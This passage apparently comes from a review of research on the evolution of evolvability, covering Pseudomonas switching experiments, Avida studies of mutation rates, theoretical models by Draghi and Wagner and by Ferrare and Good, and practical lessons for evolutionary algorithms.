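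Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and expect such strict selection on lineages to be rare in nature, but they see a close parallel in disease-causing bacteria, which must repeatedly escape an immune system and often carry similar repeats. Only one metapopulation in four evolved the local switch, so the experiment shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

### Digital organisms that mutate too little

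Selection can reduce evolvability when there is no deadline for adapting. Clune, Misevic and colleagues studied this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), using Avida, a virtual world where small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. A program's speed doubles with each logic function it can perform.

Populations of 3,600 programs first evolved at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations, with 50 runs per rate. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per offspring. In a second experiment, each program inherited its own mutation rate, with small random changes. The populations ended far below the best rate whether they started above or below it, and those that started above it did not settle there on the way down.

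| Mutation rate | Final fitness, in doublings of the ancestor's |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value | 48 |
| Free to evolve, starting high | 15 |
| Free to evolve, starting low | 4 |

Most mutations with any effect are harmful, and the harm is immediate, so selection favors low mutation rates in the short term. In the first 50 generations, the lowest fixed rate gave the highest fitness, and the eventual best rate took the lead only after about 230. Clune and colleagues put programs with the best rate in competition with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the non-mutating programs drove the others extinct within 40 generations, despite being unable to improve any further. Self-adapting step sizes shrink on ridges for much the same reason.

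To test when selection produces the best mutation rate, the team built simpler landscapes with valleys of different widths between the peaks. With no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. As the valley widened, the best rate rose, but the evolved rate fell by orders of magnitude. A low rate also makes crossing a valley less likely, which gives even lower rates more time to take over.

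In 250 contests across a fitness valley, a lineage with the best mutation rate replaced one with a quarter of that rate 149 times. When one of its members started on the far side of the valley, it won 242 times, so the time spent waiting to cross affected the outcome. Clune and colleagues conclude that on complex problems a high fixed mutation rate will often do better than one that evolves, although the fixed rate has to suit the problem.

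#### Changing environments

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues used Avida with two environments, each rewarding functions that the other penalised. After about 30,000 generations, they made every possible single and double mutant of the most common program, about three million in all, and counted those perfectly adapted to the opposite environment. The median count was about 45,800 when the environment had switched every 30 generations, 4,556 when it had switched every 300, 16 when the rewarded functions had changed at random, and one when the environment had stayed constant.

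Mutation rates also stayed higher when the environment switched every 30 generations. In populations that started at 0.001 mutations per instruction, the median rate ended at 0.0009, compared with 0.000007 in a constant environment. Kumawat and colleagues take this as evidence that selection can optimise mutation rates under the right kind of environmental change. But populations that started at 0.0001 ended at only 0.0002, so the two groups had not converged on a single best rate. Clune and colleagues had also tried changing environments and still found rates that were too low.

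The two forms of evolvability helped in different situations. Having many mutants suited to the other environment sped up adaptation when a familiar environment returned. It did not help with 127 entirely new functions, but programs with higher mutation rates evolved more of them. Moving the evolved mutation rates into other programs reproduced this difference.

### Can selection favour a benefit that comes later?

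Draghi and Wagner (2008) argue in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model* that natural selection can favour evolvability without foresight, because it can act on how well lineages adapted in the past. They are responding to a common objection that selection favours organisms that do well now, so it should not preserve a capacity whose benefits lie in an unknown future. Whether past selection prepares lineages for the future depends on how closely future changes resemble earlier ones, which experiments can measure.

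Critics also argue that only whole populations evolve, so selection for evolvability would need competition between populations. Draghi and Wagner answer with an equation from 1981 for two genotypes in one asexual population, with shares p and q:

dp/dt = pq(m₁ − m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean fitnesses of the two genotypes' carriers. If the first genotype adapts faster, m₁ eventually exceeds m₂, and its share grows by ordinary selection between individuals.

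Suppose the more evolvable genotype starts with 1% of the population and a fitness disadvantage of 0.05, and gains 0.001 per generation on its rival. Its share falls to 0.3% by generation 50, when the two are equally fit. Its share returns to 1% by generation 100 and reaches half by about generation 158. In a population of 200, however, 0.3% is less than one individual, so the genotype would probably die out before its advantage appeared.

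Draghi and Wagner tested the idea with simulated organisms that have two genes, each an arrow on a plane. The organism's traits are given by the point reached by placing the arrows end to end, and its fitness depends on how close that point is to a target. Mutations often change an arrow's length but rarely its direction. Most mutations therefore move the point along one line when the arrows are nearly parallel, but mutations can move it anywhere when the arrows are at right angles.

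The target moved every 1,000 generations, and each simulation ran for a million. Wide angles became much more common than chance would predict, mainly because new angles took longer to take over populations that had wide ones. Mutants with wide angles did not spread more often overall. When the target stayed still, the angle did not evolve in any consistent direction.

In sexual organisms, recombination can separate a gene that raises evolvability from the useful mutations it helped to produce. Draghi and Wagner accept that this is a serious problem for genes that raise the mutation rate across the genome. The problem is less serious when the useful mutation works only in combination with the gene. In their simulations, wide angles evolved with or without recombination.

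*Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) found that simulated populations of logic circuits and RNA molecules that had evolved under changing combinations of the same subgoals later adapted quickly even to combinations they had not faced before.

### When evolvability can outweigh an immediate cost

An evolvable lineage has to survive until its advantage appears. Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, calculated when this is likely in a large asexual population where many beneficial mutations compete at once. A lineage in such a population usually needs several more improvements before it can take over, so its supply of future mutations affects its chances. In a small population, one beneficial mutation usually spreads before the next appears, so the supply of future mutations matters less.

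Let N be the population size, U the rate of beneficial mutations and s their typical benefit. Suppose a new mutation raises the benefit of later ones to s′ and has no immediate effect on fitness. For modest increases, its probability p of taking over is roughly

ln(Np) ≈ [1 − (s/s′)²] · ln√(Ns · NU).

A neutral mutation's chance of taking over a population of size N is 1/N. With N = 100 million, s = 1% and U = 1 in 100,000, a mutation that raises the benefits of later mutations by a fifth is about 24 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. Its chance is still only about one in four million, so most such mutations disappear.

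Ferrare and Good found that selection can still favour these mutations even if they reduce fitness by more than a typical beneficial mutation adds. In large populations, selection depends much more on the size of future benefits than on how often they occur. Raising the mutation rate would match the advantage of an ordinary beneficial mutation only if the rate rose by several orders of magnitude. The most beneficial mutations dominate the calculation. This fits the *E. coli* result, where losing access to a few good mutations may have been enough to reverse the outcome.

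Selection can still favour a mutation that rules out all further improvement if its immediate benefit is about 40% of the lead that the fittest individuals have over the average. The theory assumes a constant environment, no recombination, and a change in evolvability that lasts for at least a few further mutations.

A mechanism that looks useful for evolution may have spread for other reasons. *The SOS response increases bacterial fitness, but not evolvability* reports a test of a bacterial response to DNA damage. With a low dose of an antibiotic, bacteria without a working response started 8% less fit than normal ones but caught up over 190 generations. The response helped the bacteria grow but did not make them adapt faster.

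### What an engineer can control

An engineer can set a deadline for adapting, replace lineages that miss it, and choose how often the task changes. These conditions led to selection for evolvability in the *Pseudomonas* and changing-environment experiments. In software, the engineer can also fix the mutation rate, which avoids the decline Clune and colleagues observed, and can run populations large enough for a temporarily weaker lineage to survive.

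The timing of environmental changes has to suit the population. In Avida, switching the environment every three generations was too fast for lineages to adapt, and mutation rates fell almost as they did in a constant environment. If too few lineages can meet a deadline, all of them may die, as in the fourth *Pseudomonas* metapopulation. *First explore, then settle*, by Jiménez-Sánchez, Ortega-Sabater and colleagues, describes a mathematical model in which highly evolvable populations could also go extinct if evolvability carried a disadvantage and selection was strong.

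Other conditions depend on the organism, or on how a program represents its candidates. Several variants must be able to succeed in the present yet produce different offspring, and the offspring must inherit the difference. *Pseudomonas* could evolve its switch because the seven-letter sequence happened to be next to four matching letters, in a gene that controlled the required trait. A neural network with a switch weight near zero is similarly arranged, but an evolution strategy that adds equal noise to every weight cannot raise the mutation rate of that weight alone. The programmer would have to make mutation rates heritable for individual weights, and use deadlines or long comparisons to keep selection from reducing them.
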